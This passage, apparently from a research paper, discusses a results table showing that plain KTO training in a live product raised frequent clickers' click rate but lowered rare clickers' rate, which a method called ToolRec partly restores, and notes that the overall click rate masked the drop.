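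The last two columns of the table show a selection effect in a live product. Frequent clickers made about 17 times as many taps in total as rare clickers, so they supply far more of the desirable examples. Plain KTO raised the click rate of frequent clickers but lowered that of rare clickers from 9.39% to 9.04%. ToolRec brought the rare clickers' rate back up to 9.45%, slightly above where it started, but improved the frequent clickers' rate less than plain KTO did. The overall click rate alone would have hidden the drop among rare clickers, because plain KTO looked like a clear success on that measure.
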